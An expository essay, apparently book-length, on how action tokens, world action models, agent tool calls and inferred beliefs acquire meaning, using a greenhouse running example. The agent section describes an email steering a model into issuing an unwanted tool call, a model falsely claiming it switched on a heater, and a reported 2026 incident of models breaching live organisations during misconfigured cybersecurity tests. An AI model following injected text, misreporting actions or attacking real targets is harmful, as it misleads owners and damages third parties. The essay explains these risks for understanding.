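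Developers usually take such ranges from recorded data. They rescale the recorded movements to a standard interval, such as −1 to 1, and train the model on the result. The software then has to *unnormalise* the model's output, which *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) defines as converting it back into physical units for a particular task or robot. The training data therefore affect what a token stands for. In an example from *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (2026), the same physical shift falls into different bins under the statistics of two datasets, although both use the same 256-bin scheme.

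The direction of a movement can change too, because each axis has its own range. Suppose the model outputs half the maximum on both x and y. On an arm whose maximum is 4 cm on both axes, the gripper moves 2 cm along each, at 45 degrees. If the maximum on y is 1 cm instead, the gripper moves 2 cm along x and 0.5 cm along y, at about 14 degrees, and may miss the tomato.

*Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) treats the unnormalisation setting as a safety problem, because changing it can change the robot's physical action even when the camera image, the network and its internal output stay the same. A published description of a model can identify the right network but omit this setting or the gripper convention. Engineers can catch the mismatch before the robot moves by comparing the settings. According to *FAN* (2026), commands may also refer to either the joints or the tool at the end of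 the arm, and they may be absolute or relative. A decoded value of 10 cm could therefore mean "move 10 cm further" or "go to the 10 cm mark". As with the Mars orbiter's units, nobody can tell from a valid number alone that the two ends are using different conventions.

After a model's output is decoded into a movement, the robot still has to carry it out. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe how a controller computes commands from the selected action and sensor feedback, and actuators apply them to the robot's body. They also point out that a gripper can close without securing a cup, so a successful command doesn't imply a successful task.

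### Vocabularies for longer movements

RT-2's scheme needs a token for every part of every step. Many newer robots plan a *chunk* of movement at a time. For a robot with two arms and 14 joints, a chunk of 50 steps would take 50 × 14 = 700 tokens.

*FAST* (2025) shortens the message by describing the shape of the whole movement. Suppose the gripper slows down along one axis, with successive shifts of 5, 4, 3 and 2 mm. A discrete cosine transform rewrites these as amounts of four fixed patterns, the first of which is constant. The amounts are about 7, 2.2, 0 and 0.2, which round to 7, 2, 0 and 0. FAST then uses byte-pair encoding, a compression method that gives frequent runs of numbers their own tokens. The decoder reverses these steps and gets 4.8, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.2 mm. (This example leaves out FAST's rescaling.) If the second amount were 3 instead of 2, all four shifts would change, to about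 5.5, 4.3, 2.7 and 1.5 mm. Unlike RT-2, FAST usually has no single number that sets the gripper's movement along x at a given moment.

Other tokenisers learn their vocabulary. A network called a VQ-VAE learns a numbered list of codes, the *codebook*, and a decoder that turns combinations of codes into movements. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) tested how much information such tokens carry about the verb in the robot's instruction, such as "push" or "fold". In 27,271 recorded episodes with 17 verbs, the original movements carried about 1.26 bits of information about the verb. Simple bins, FAST and an ordinary VQ-VAE all kept less, and generally lost more as they compressed the movements further.

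Li and colleagues then trained a tokeniser whose codes also had to let a vision-language model reproduce the instruction. In simulation, robots that used these codes succeeded in 71.9% of attempts, compared with 42.7% for a VQ-VAE trained only to reproduce movements and 31.2% for FAST. Some codes became highly specific to one kind of action, such as flipping. Saying that such a code means "flip" combines its association with the word, which comes from the training data, with its effect on the arm, which comes from the decoder. If someone rearranged the decoder's codebook, the code would still match flipping in the old recordings but would produce some other movement.

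The term "action token" is also broader than it sounds. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies it to eight kinds of output, including computer code, pictures of a goal, descriptions in ordinary language and reasoning. Some robots use no tokens for movement. Their diffusion or flow models turn random noise directly into a chunk of movement, as *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) explains.

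### When one network predicts images and moves the robot

Diffusion and flow models can also generate video, which has led to robots that predict what their cameras will see. A *world model* predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes a given action. An ordinary VLA outputs only actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses the term *world action model* for a model that chooses actions and links that choice to a prediction of future observations.

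Robots can link predicted images to movements in several ways. In the oldest, the network first generates images of the future, and a second component computes the movements that would turn the present scene into the predicted one. The predicted image is both a forecast and a goal. If it shows a tomato in the basket and the tomato ends up on the floor, the forecast was wrong and the goal was not reached. Millikan would call this a pushmi-pullyu representation. Other systems generate images and movements together, and some predict images only during training.

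A system that generates both actions and predictions needs some way to tell them apart. The network in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) has separate decoders for video and movement. *Action Images* (2026) instead encodes movements as images, so they have the same form as the video.

### Eleven frames, one of them for action

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford University, represents everything as *latent frames*, which are grids of numbers. It adapts a video model, Cosmos-Predict2, without changing its architecture. That model compresses images into latent frames and generates new frames by starting from noise and removing it in several passes. For a robot with three cameras, Cosmos Policy uses a row of 11 latent frames.

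| Place in the row | Content | When the robot acts without planning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | needed only for the video format |
| 2 | current position of the robot | supplied as input |
| 3–5 | current camera images | supplied as input |
| 6 | next chunk of movement | generated and executed |
| 7 | future position of the robot | generated and discarded |
| 8–10 | future camera images | generated and discarded |
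| 11 | value, an estimate of how well the task will go | generated and discarded |

The process works as follows:

1. During training, the software puts blank images in the places for positions, movements and value, and the video model's encoder turns the whole row into latent frames.
2. The software overwrites those blank frames with the real numbers, rescaled to between −1 and 1. It repeats the numbers until they fill the frame. If a frame holds 28 × 28 × 16 = 12,544 numbers and a chunk has 32 steps of 7 numbers, or 224 in all, the frame contains 56 copies of the chunk.
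3. When the robot is working, frames 2 to 5 contain its current position and camera images, and frames 6 to 11 start as noise. The network removes the noise from all six together, in 5 or 10 passes.
4. The software takes frame 6, averages the copies, converts the result into the robot's units and sends it to the robot.

The robot executes the sixth grid as a movement because of its place in the row. The builders trained the network and wrote the software to use the same order. Nothing inside the grid marks it as a movement, so if a programmer made the software read frame 9 in the same way, averaging would still yield 224 numbers, and the arm would make some pointless movement based on a picture.

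The sixth frame doesn't always hold a command. In half of the training examples, the network has to generate the movement. In another quarter, the software supplies the movement and the network has to predict what follows, so the numbers in frame 6 are a supposition ("if the arm does this").

When the robot plans, the network generates several candidate movements. A second copy of the network, trained further on 648 recorded attempts, predicts three possible futures for each candidate and estimates the value of each future five times. The software combines the 15 estimates for each candidate and executes the candidate with the best result. The rejected candidates have the same format and the same place in the row as the executed one, so only the software's selection turns a supposed movement into a command.

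The system succeeded in 98.5% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm, and 67.1% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. On a real two-armed robot, it scored 93.6 out of 100, based on how much of each task the robot completed. Planning added 12.5 points on the two hardest real tasks, but choosing each two-second chunk of movement took about five seconds.

Predictions can be useful even if the software discards them. When the builders trained a version without the future frames and the value as extra targets, average success fell by 1.5 percentage points. The network also generates all six frames together, so a predicted image can influence the movement before the software discards it. An engineer who looked only at the network's outputs would miss this influence.

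Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*, built a model that explicitly labels each movement's role with a noise level. Zero marks a movement that the network should take as given, and a higher number marks one that it still has to generate. Training on both roles raised the model's success rate on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, to 59.3%, compared with 53.4% and 52.5% for two versions that never treated movements as given. The label resembles the mood markers in Chen's signalling game, but it distinguishes the roles only while the network is running. Once the network has removed all the noise, a generated command looks just like a movement supplied as a supposition.

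### Does the robot need the pictures?

Generating images is slow, so several groups have tried to skip this step while the robot is running. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of one model and tested them on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots.

| Image prediction in training | Image prediction at run time | LIBERO | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
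| yes | together with the movement | 98.5% | 90.6% |
| yes | before the movement | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| yes | none | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| no | none | 93.5% | 83.8% |

Dropping the images at run time barely changed the robot's score, whereas dropping them from training lowered it by several points. The robot responded in 190 milliseconds without generating images, compared with 810 when it generated them first. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) reports 103 milliseconds without images and 538 with joint prediction for the same design on different hardware. Yuan and colleagues concluded that image prediction may be useful mainly for what the network learns from it.

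Running the robot without the pictures to see whether they guide it resembles disconnecting the greenhouse wire to find out what it does. The result depends on the task. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) compared the same kind of design with one that generates images of the future first, using tasks and places that were not in the training data. In simulation, the design without future images succeeded in 9.2% of attempts and the other in 96.7%. On real robots, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. Without the images, the robot sometimes handled objects unrelated to its instruction. When told to put three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one in 80% of attempts but never all three.

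These results come from only 20 trials per task, and Kapoor and colleagues were proposing a rival method. On a modified version of LIBERO, they found that the gap was much smaller, 51.6% against 44.5%, when they trained the image and movement parts together. Still, both groups found that the images hardly matter on familiar tasks. This fits with a robot that has learned which movement suits a familiar scene and needs a prediction only when the scene is new.

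A rough predicted image, or internal activity that could have become one, seems to guide a robot arm almost as well as a sharp image. Kapoor and colleagues' own system never produces a finished image. It runs the video network once, starting from random noise, and passes the network's internal activity to the part that chooses movements. Its success rate came close to that of the system with full images, with about a sixth of the delay. *Efficient-WAM* (2026) keeps the images but refines them in two passes instead of ten, which reduced the delay from about 430 to 139 milliseconds and lowered the success rate by 0.8 percentage points.

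### Tool calls, replies and private reasoning

Software agents have the same sorting problem as robots. An agent's language model produces only tokens, whether it is answering a question, editing a file or buying a train ticket. A surrounding program, the *runtime*, determines what happens to those tokens. Developers typically train the model to put special marker tokens around certain stretches of output, and write the runtime to treat each kind of stretch differently.

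Suppose the greenhouse owner connects such an agent to a tool called set_heater, and the model produces the string set_heater("on").

| Where the string occurs | What the runtime does with it | Effect on the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| between markers for a tool call | runs the tool | the heater comes on |
| between markers for private reasoning | stores it or hides it from the owner | none yet |
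| in the reply | displays it to the owner | none, unless the owner acts on it |

Before running a tool, the runtime normally checks that the tool is on its list and that the arguments have the right form, so set_heater("purple") fails. The model then receives an error message as new input and can try again. Some runtimes prevent such errors by letting the model choose only tokens that continue a valid call, much as RT-2's software restricts the robot's vocabulary. After a successful call, the runtime adds the tool's result to the model's input, and the next tokens can depend on it.

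Private reasoning is text that the model produces on the way to a reply or a call. It is private only in the sense that the owner may not see it. The model's later output depends on it, so a line such as "the seedlings will freeze tonight" may lead to a call that switches on the heater. The reasoning therefore has a consumer, namely the model itself. (Whether its words keep their ordinary meanings is a separate question.)

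When the owner asks the agent how it switches on the heater, a helpful reply quotes the call, but the runtime could mistake the quotation for a real call. Philosophers distinguish between *using* an expression and *mentioning* it, and writers mark the difference with quotation marks. For an agent, the difference depends on how the runtime recognises a call. A special marker has its own number in the model's vocabulary. If the model spells out the marker's name letter by letter, the result may look identical on the screen but consists of different tokens. A runtime that looks for the marker's number will therefore display the quoted call without switching on the heater. But a runtime that first converts the output to plain text and then searches for anything that looks like a call may run the quoted call and switch on the heater.

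The opposite mistake is easier to overlook. Suppose the model writes a correct call without the markers, then adds "I have switched on the heater." The runtime displays both lines as text, and the heater stays off. The second line is a false report. The first line never reached the heater, although it looks like a command that the heater failed to carry out.

A tool call can also contain text that looks like another call. For example, the agent may call a tool to save the text `set_heater("on")` to a file. The runtime executes the save call and only stores the text inside it. If a scheduled program later runs the file, that text becomes a command, as the greenhouse diary did.

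Agents also read text from outside. An email may contain something that looks like a tool call, and a careful runtime encodes it as ordinary characters so that it can't run directly. The email may still lead the model to produce its own call with the correct markers. The parser will correctly recognize that output as a call, but the markers don't establish that the owner wanted it.

An owner who worries about this can set the runtime to show her each call and wait for her approval. Until she approves, the call is only a proposal, and the agent is closer to what Karnofsky called a tool. Her approval changes how the runtime responds to the string but leaves the string itself the same.

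### Simulated and live targets

Even if the runtime sorts every string correctly, the sorting doesn't determine what a call acts on. Developers often test agents in simulations. For the greenhouse, they could connect set_heater to a program that simulates the building and returns made-up temperatures. The agent would produce the same call, the runtime would parse it the same way, and the tool could return the same answer, "heater on, 12 °C". The only difference would be whether the tool controls a real heater or a simulated one.

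Someone can tell the model that its calls go to a simulated greenhouse, but this can be false. If an engineer copies the settings from the live system and forgets to change the address, the calls will heat a real building even though the prompt describes a simulation.

A mistake of this general kind affected three organisations in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached them during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests". The evaluations treated the organisations' live systems as part of a test.

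Distinguishing the two directions of fit shows where the error was. The commands took effect, but the description of the targets as test systems was false, as were the sensor readings under the leaking hose.

A more explicit label wouldn't have helped, because writing "simulation" in a prompt doesn't make a target simulated. Someone has to check where the connection leads, as with the greenhouse wire. Engineers can also block every route from the test to outside systems. This protects real organisations even when the prompt wrongly describes the target as simulated and everyone involved believes it.

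## Can a system's beliefs be inferred from its behaviour?

Engineers can check what a signal means against a data sheet, a label file or a network address. A locust's neurons have no such documentation, and the people who train a neural network usually document only its inputs and outputs. An observer who wants to know what such a system believes has to infer it from the system's behaviour. Philosophers of language have asked the same question about speakers of an unknown language. The mathematical results agree that behaviour rules out many interpretation maps, but that settling on one also requires an assumption about the system's goals, competence or both.

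### When can a machine's states count as beliefs?

An observer can call a thermostat's state a belief without committing to much. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) worked out what the observer commits to if she takes the word seriously. They start with a machine that has a set of internal states and a rule for how each input changes the state. The observer adds a model of the world, which specifies some hidden facts, how they change over time, and how likely they make each input. She also adds an interpretation map ψ, which assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden facts.

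The map is admissible if these probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose input s takes the machine from state y to state y′. The belief assigned to y′ must then be the one that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting with the belief assigned to y and learning s. As an equation, for every hidden fact h,

P(h and s, given the belief at y) = P(s, given the belief at y) × ψ(h | y′).

In the greenhouse, for example, a sensor sends the memory cell a high or low voltage once an hour, and the cell switches to the matching state, so it stores only the last reading. Suppose the observer's model is that each hour is cold with probability 0.5, regardless of the previous hour, and that the sensor sends a high voltage in 90% of cold hours and 10% of warm ones. Her map then assigns a 0.9 probability of cold to the high state and 0.1 to the low state.

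The map can be checked against a high reading. Whichever state the cell is in just before the reading, the model gives a probability of 0.5 that the coming hour is cold. The probability of cold together with a high reading is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability of a high reading is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. After the reading, the probability of cold should therefore be 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, which is the value the map assigns to the high state the cell is now in. The same calculation works for a low reading, so the map is admissible. Several other maps are also admissible.

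| Observer's model | Probability of cold, high state | Probability of cold, low state | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours are independent, sensor is right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| Sensor is always right | 1 | 0 | yes |
| As in the first row, but high voltage indicates warmth | 0.1 | 0.9 | yes |
| Hours are independent, readings are unrelated to temperature | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Temperature stays the same 80% of the time, sensor is right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | no |

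The last map fails because a reasoner with that model would keep track of more than the cell can store. If cold weather tends to last, a high reading after another high reading should raise the probability of cold to about 0.96, while a high reading after a low one should raise it only to about 0.76. Both sequences leave the cell in the same state, and the map can assign only one belief to that state. Replacing 0.9 and 0.1 with other numbers doesn't help. Only a machine with more than two states could be interpreted as holding this view of the weather.

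The test therefore limits which maps the observer can use, but several remain, including one that reverses what the voltages stand for. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and leave open that something outside the dynamics, such as a designer's intention or natural selection, could favour one map. The map also doesn't have to fit the real world. If cold spells in this greenhouse do last for days, the first map is still admissible, and the cell's beliefs about the weather are consistent but wrong.

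Sometimes the admissible maps differ even in what the beliefs are about. One of the paper's machines counts two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails. We can interpret it as estimating a coin's bias, with every bias equally likely at the start, or as deciding only whether the coin lands heads three quarters of the time or one quarter of the time. After three heads and one tail, the first interpretation gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads. Under the second interpretation, each head multiplies the odds in favour of three quarters by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds are 9 to 1 and the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.7.

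The test is also very strict about noise. If every state can follow every other state on every input, even with a tiny probability, the only maps that pass are those that assign the same belief to every state. A memory cell that flips at random once in a billion hours would fail to have beliefs about the temperature for that reason alone. That can't be right for real hardware, so a useful version of the theory probably has to tolerate approximate updating. Virgo and colleagues expect that such versions exist but don't supply one.

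### Does a good thermostat need a model?

The memory cell only receives inputs. For systems that also act, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but their theorem covers only regulators that are not needlessly complicated. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers all good regulators, but only by letting the observer supply part of the model.

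The setting is an agent and an environment that take turns affecting each other. The observer picks a *good set*, the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. A *regulating set* is a non-empty subset of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. If a regulating set exists, the agent is a good regulator.

This theory represents beliefs as sets of environment states, which are simpler than probabilities. A belief map assigns to each agent state the set of environment states the agent "considers possible". The map is *consistent* if, after every action and sensor reading, the new set includes every environment state compatible with the old set, the action and the reading. The new set may include other states too, because the agent is allowed to forget.

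Suppose a thermostat with two states, on and off, controls the heater in a greenhouse. The greenhouse warms by one degree an hour when the heater is on and cools by one degree an hour when it is off. After each change in temperature, the sensor reports "cold" at 10 °C or below, which sets the thermostat to on, or "warm" at 11 °C or above, which sets it to off. The owner wants the temperature to stay between 9 and 12 °C. If the thermostat is on at 10 °C, it is off at 11 °C an hour later and on at 10 °C again an hour after that. These two combinations of state and temperature form a regulating set. Two larger sets of combinations are also regulating sets.

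| Regulating set | Temperatures considered possible when on | Temperatures considered possible when off |
|---|---|---|
| smallest | 10 | 11 |
| middle | 9, 10 | 11, 12 |
| largest | 9, 10, 11 | 10, 11, 12 |

The table also shows the idea of the proof. We get a belief map from a regulating set by listing, for each agent state, the environment states that occur with it in the set. If the true temperature is on the current list, the agent and environment are inside the regulating set. They can't leave it, so the next temperature is on the next list. The beliefs therefore never exclude a state that the evidence leaves open, as consistency requires. Reversing the argument gives a way to get from a consistent map to a set that the agent and environment never leave. Because the regulating set lies inside the good set, every temperature that the thermostat's beliefs allow is one that the owner wants.

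This is close to a translation from one vocabulary into another, and Virgo and colleagues describe the two maps in the theorem as the regulating set and good set "in disguise". The theorem does show that a system needs very little to have a model in this sense. A doorstop is a good regulator of a door that people want open. It has only one state, so the theorem assigns it a single, unchanging belief that the door is in some state from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues regard this model as trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose states have to change with the evidence for the case to be solved. They have no measure of how trivial a model is, though, and most interesting systems lie between the two.

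On their view, the observer chooses what counts as the agent, what the agent is trying to do, and how to interpret it as doing that. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom ascribing beliefs to a system means taking a stance towards it. But the observer can't choose freely. If she said that the thermostat's on state means "exactly 9 °C", she would be wrong, because an hour later the greenhouse is at 10 °C and the thermostat is still on. McCarthy couldn't decide which of two sets of beliefs to ascribe to his thermostat. The table lists three sets of beliefs for a simpler device, all consistent with everything it does.

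### The same choices from different beliefs

In the regulator theorem, the observer stipulates what the agent wants. Suppose she instead tries to infer both the beliefs and the values of a decision maker from its choices. According to standard decision theory, it picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ p(s) u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, p(s) is the probability of s, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in s. Now give each state any positive number c(s). Multiply each probability by c(s) and divide by the total K = Σ c(s) p(s), so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Then divide every utility in state s by c(s). The new expected utility is

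EU′(a) = Σ [c(s) p(s) / K] × [u(a, s) / c(s)] = EU(a) / K.

The c(s) cancel, leaving every action's expected utility divided by the same positive number. This doesn't change the ranking of actions, so it doesn't change any choice.

Suppose a program decides each evening whether to heat a greenhouse. It gives frost a probability of 0.2. If the greenhouse is unheated, frost will kill tomatoes worth 100. Heating costs 10 and prevents the damage. Now let c be 4 for frost and 1 for no frost. Multiplying each probability by its c and adding the results gives K = 4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the new probability of frost is 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5.

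| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of frost | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Loss from an unheated frost | 100 | 25 |
| Loss from heating on a frosty night | 10 | 2.5 |
| Loss from heating on a mild night | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss without heating | 20 | 12.5 |
| Expected loss with heating | 10 | 6.25 |

The program heats under both descriptions, whether it thinks frost is unlikely but very bad, or as likely as not but much less bad.

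Offering the program insurance against frost would not reveal whether it uses the original or the rescaled numbers, because the most it should pay is the same with either. Suppose the insurance pays 10 if there is frost. With the original numbers, the program should pay up to 0.2 × 10 = 2. With the rescaled numbers, money is worth a quarter as much on frosty nights, so the payout's expected value is 0.5 × 10/4 = 1.25. A premium of x is also worth less on those nights, so its expected cost is 0.5 × x/4 + 0.5 × x = 0.625x. The highest acceptable premium is therefore 1.25 / 0.625 = 2.

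The rescaling is ruled out if we assume *state-independent utility*, which means that an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. Paying for heating lowers utility by 10 every night in the original column, but by 2.5 or 10 in the rescaled column, depending on the weather. If a given payment must always lower utility by the same amount, c has to be the same number for every state, and the probabilities can't change. The statistician Leonard Savage's theorem derives a single set of probabilities from a rational agent's preferences by attaching utilities to outcomes alone.

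The assumption looks harmless for a heating bill, but less so for a person who would value money less when seriously ill. Choices alone can't test whether it holds in the form needed here, because both columns of the table lead to the same choices. The program's builder could look up how it stores its costs, but that is evidence about the mechanism, not about behaviour.

### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

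So far we have assumed that the decision maker is perfectly rational. People aren't, and trained systems may not be either. This matters for *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for inferring a *reward function* from someone's behaviour. A reward function gives a score to each action in each situation, and the behaviour is meant to maximise that score. These methods usually assume that the person acts optimally, or does so except for random slips.

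Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They assumed the observer knows how the environment works and the agent's whole *policy*, which is what it would do in every situation. She must split the policy into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A split is compatible with the behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function gives the observed policy.

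If we assume nothing about how an agent plans, every reward function is compatible with its behaviour, because we can always define a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy. Suppose someone heats her greenhouse on most cold nights but not all. She may want it heated every cold night and sometimes forget, or she may want it heated only on the nights she heats it and plan perfectly, and her behaviour fits both explanations.

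| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| live tomatoes at a reasonable cost | picks what serves this goal, but is forgetful |
| nothing at all | does what she does regardless |
| to do exactly what she does | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| not to do what she does | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| dead tomatoes and high bills | as in the first row, but works against her own goal |

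Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't single out the first row. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function. Even if the shortest program for her behaviour refers to her love of tomatoes, the second row can use that same program and add a few symbols for "and wants nothing". The three middle rows are therefore always within a small margin of the shortest possible split. The last row differs from the first only by two minus signs, so it is about as short. An assistant that relied on simplicity could conclude that she hates tomatoes and help her kill them.

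It is harder to say how much longer the first row is than the middle ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for people it is a lot longer, because a sensible split has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A split would need to get such details right. They present this as a conjecture, not a theorem. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen split is a single symbol. For a simple machine that optimises well, the sensible split might be almost as short as the rest, though the minus signs would still add almost no length.

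People still agree fairly often about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, ideas about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't get these from observation alone. An observer needs to start with some of these assumptions to infer goals from behaviour.

### Extracting a world model from a policy

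Surprisingly, given this background, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that behaviour reveals a model of the world, for agents that are good at many tasks. People use "world model" in several senses (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues mean a table of *transition probabilities*, which gives how likely each next state is for each state and action.

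They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change. The agent is given a goal, which is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, its chance of success is at least 90% of a perfect agent's.

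The extraction works by giving the agent awkward choices. Suppose an agent runs the greenhouse, whose old heater lights with probability 0.7 when switched on. A tester who doesn't know this number tells the agent to achieve either of two goals:

- press the left button, then try to light the heater ten times, with at most k successes;
- press the right button, then try ten times, with more than k successes.

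The agent can't influence whether the heater lights, so it can only do well by pressing the button for the more likely result. The tester raises k until the agent switches from right to left.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |

A perfect agent switches at k = 7, so the tester's estimate is (7 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.65. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole table. The tester never looks inside the agent and doesn't have to observe how the heater behaves.

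For a true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt has two sub-goals and the button adds one. With δ = 0, the bound is about 0.14, well above the actual error of 0.05. With a hundred attempts it falls to about 0.05. Longer goals can also make up for a poor agent. If δ is 0.9, so that the agent may do only a tenth as well as a perfect one, a thousand attempts give a bound of about 0.05. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent and a hundred attempts is about 0.003, three times the probability itself, so the agent might encode nothing about whether the event can happen.

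The result fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals. To choose the best next action, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a perfect agent of this kind puts no limits on the transition probabilities, because its choices would be just as good in a world where every action had the same effects. An observer can learn even less from the greenhouse thermostat, which responds only to the latest reading.

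They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and the researchers used a simpler version of the extraction procedure. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Goal depth up to 10 | Up to 50 | Up to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
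| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. With only 500 training steps, longer goals hardly reduced the error, probably because the remaining error came from gaps in what the agent had learned. But each agent had learned an explicit world model and used it to plan, so the experiment shows only that a model can be recovered from choices alone when the agent has one. For networks trained without a model, the theorem is the only evidence that one could be recovered.

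A world with 20 visible states is also much simpler than a real greenhouse. Richens and colleagues left open whether their result holds when the agent can't see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims in its title to extend the result to that case.

### What the observer has to know already

These results are consistent because they start from different information. Planning takes a world model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a world model and infers the goal. Richens and colleagues take a policy and a goal and find the world model. In each case two things are known and the third follows, given some assumption about how well the agent plans. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the goal and the planner are both unknown. In the frost example, the planner is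 known to be rational, but the beliefs and values are unknown.

In the heater test, the tester sets the goal, which counts as fully achieved or not at all, so there are no utilities to rescale. If the agent secretly cared four times as much about the left-hand goal as about the right-hand one, it would press left as soon as the chance of at most k successes passed 0.2. This happens at k = 6, so the estimate would drop from 0.65 to 0.55. The agent's values would then have affected the beliefs inferred from its behaviour, as in the frost example. With a hundred attempts, the same agent would switch at k = 66 instead of 70, and the estimate would be 0.655 instead of 0.695. The effect is smaller because the proportion of successes is more predictable in a long run, so a preference shifts the estimate less.

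The competence assumption excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's minus signs, since an agent that worked against its goals would hardly ever achieve them. The assumption is itself normative, but a tester can partly check it. If the agent achieves a goal in 60% of trials, it is doing at least 60% as well as the best possible agent, because no agent can succeed in more than 100% of trials. The tester would have to check this for each kind of goal she uses.

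Because competence means success in the real environment, the tester recovers how the environment works. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't shown that the agent uses this information to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. To recover the agent's own picture of the world, right or wrong, they assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible *judged by that picture*. The mathematics is unchanged, but counting successes can't test this assumption, since an agent with a false picture may fail often and still satisfy it.

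A doorstop succeeds at one task, which may require no more than staying put. An agent must have a detailed model if it has to succeed at many different goals that each take several steps. A behavioural test for beliefs therefore reveals little about a device with one job but could reveal a good deal about a general-purpose agent.

The heater test also assumes that the agent understands the tester's goals as she does. Suppose it took "success" to mean that the heater fails to light. It would switch at k = 3, and she would put the probability of lighting at 0.25. At k = 5 it would press left, expecting five or fewer failures, and achieve the goal as she meant it only 15% of the time. She could infer from that low score that something was wrong, but not whether the agent had misunderstood the words, misjudged the heater or wanted to fail.

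## Do a language model's words mean what they mean to us?

If a language model produces the sentence "The greenhouse is cold", the owner will read it as English. The tester in the heater test made a similar assumption in the other direction, that the agent understood her goals as she did. Long before language models existed, philosophers examined this kind of assumption by asking how anyone could interpret a completely unknown language. Some concluded that even a full record of what people say, and when, would not settle what their words refer to.

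### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit". The word could also mean "there will be a storm tonight", if the speaker believes that rabbits bring storms, but the linguist can test that by waiting for dark clouds on a day without rabbits.

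Other translations are harder to test. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit and brief stages in a rabbit's life, so a speaker whose word meant any of these would use it on the same occasions. The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether they are the same gavagai. The answer "yes" would seem to favour "rabbit", because the ear and the foot are different parts. But to ask the question, she must already have translated some local expression as "is the same as". If that expression instead means "belongs with", a speaker talking about parts will also say yes.

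Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still give incompatible translations. He called this the *indeterminacy of translation*. It goes further than underdetermination, because Quine didn't think any hidden fact made one manual correct.

### Three objects in a greenhouse

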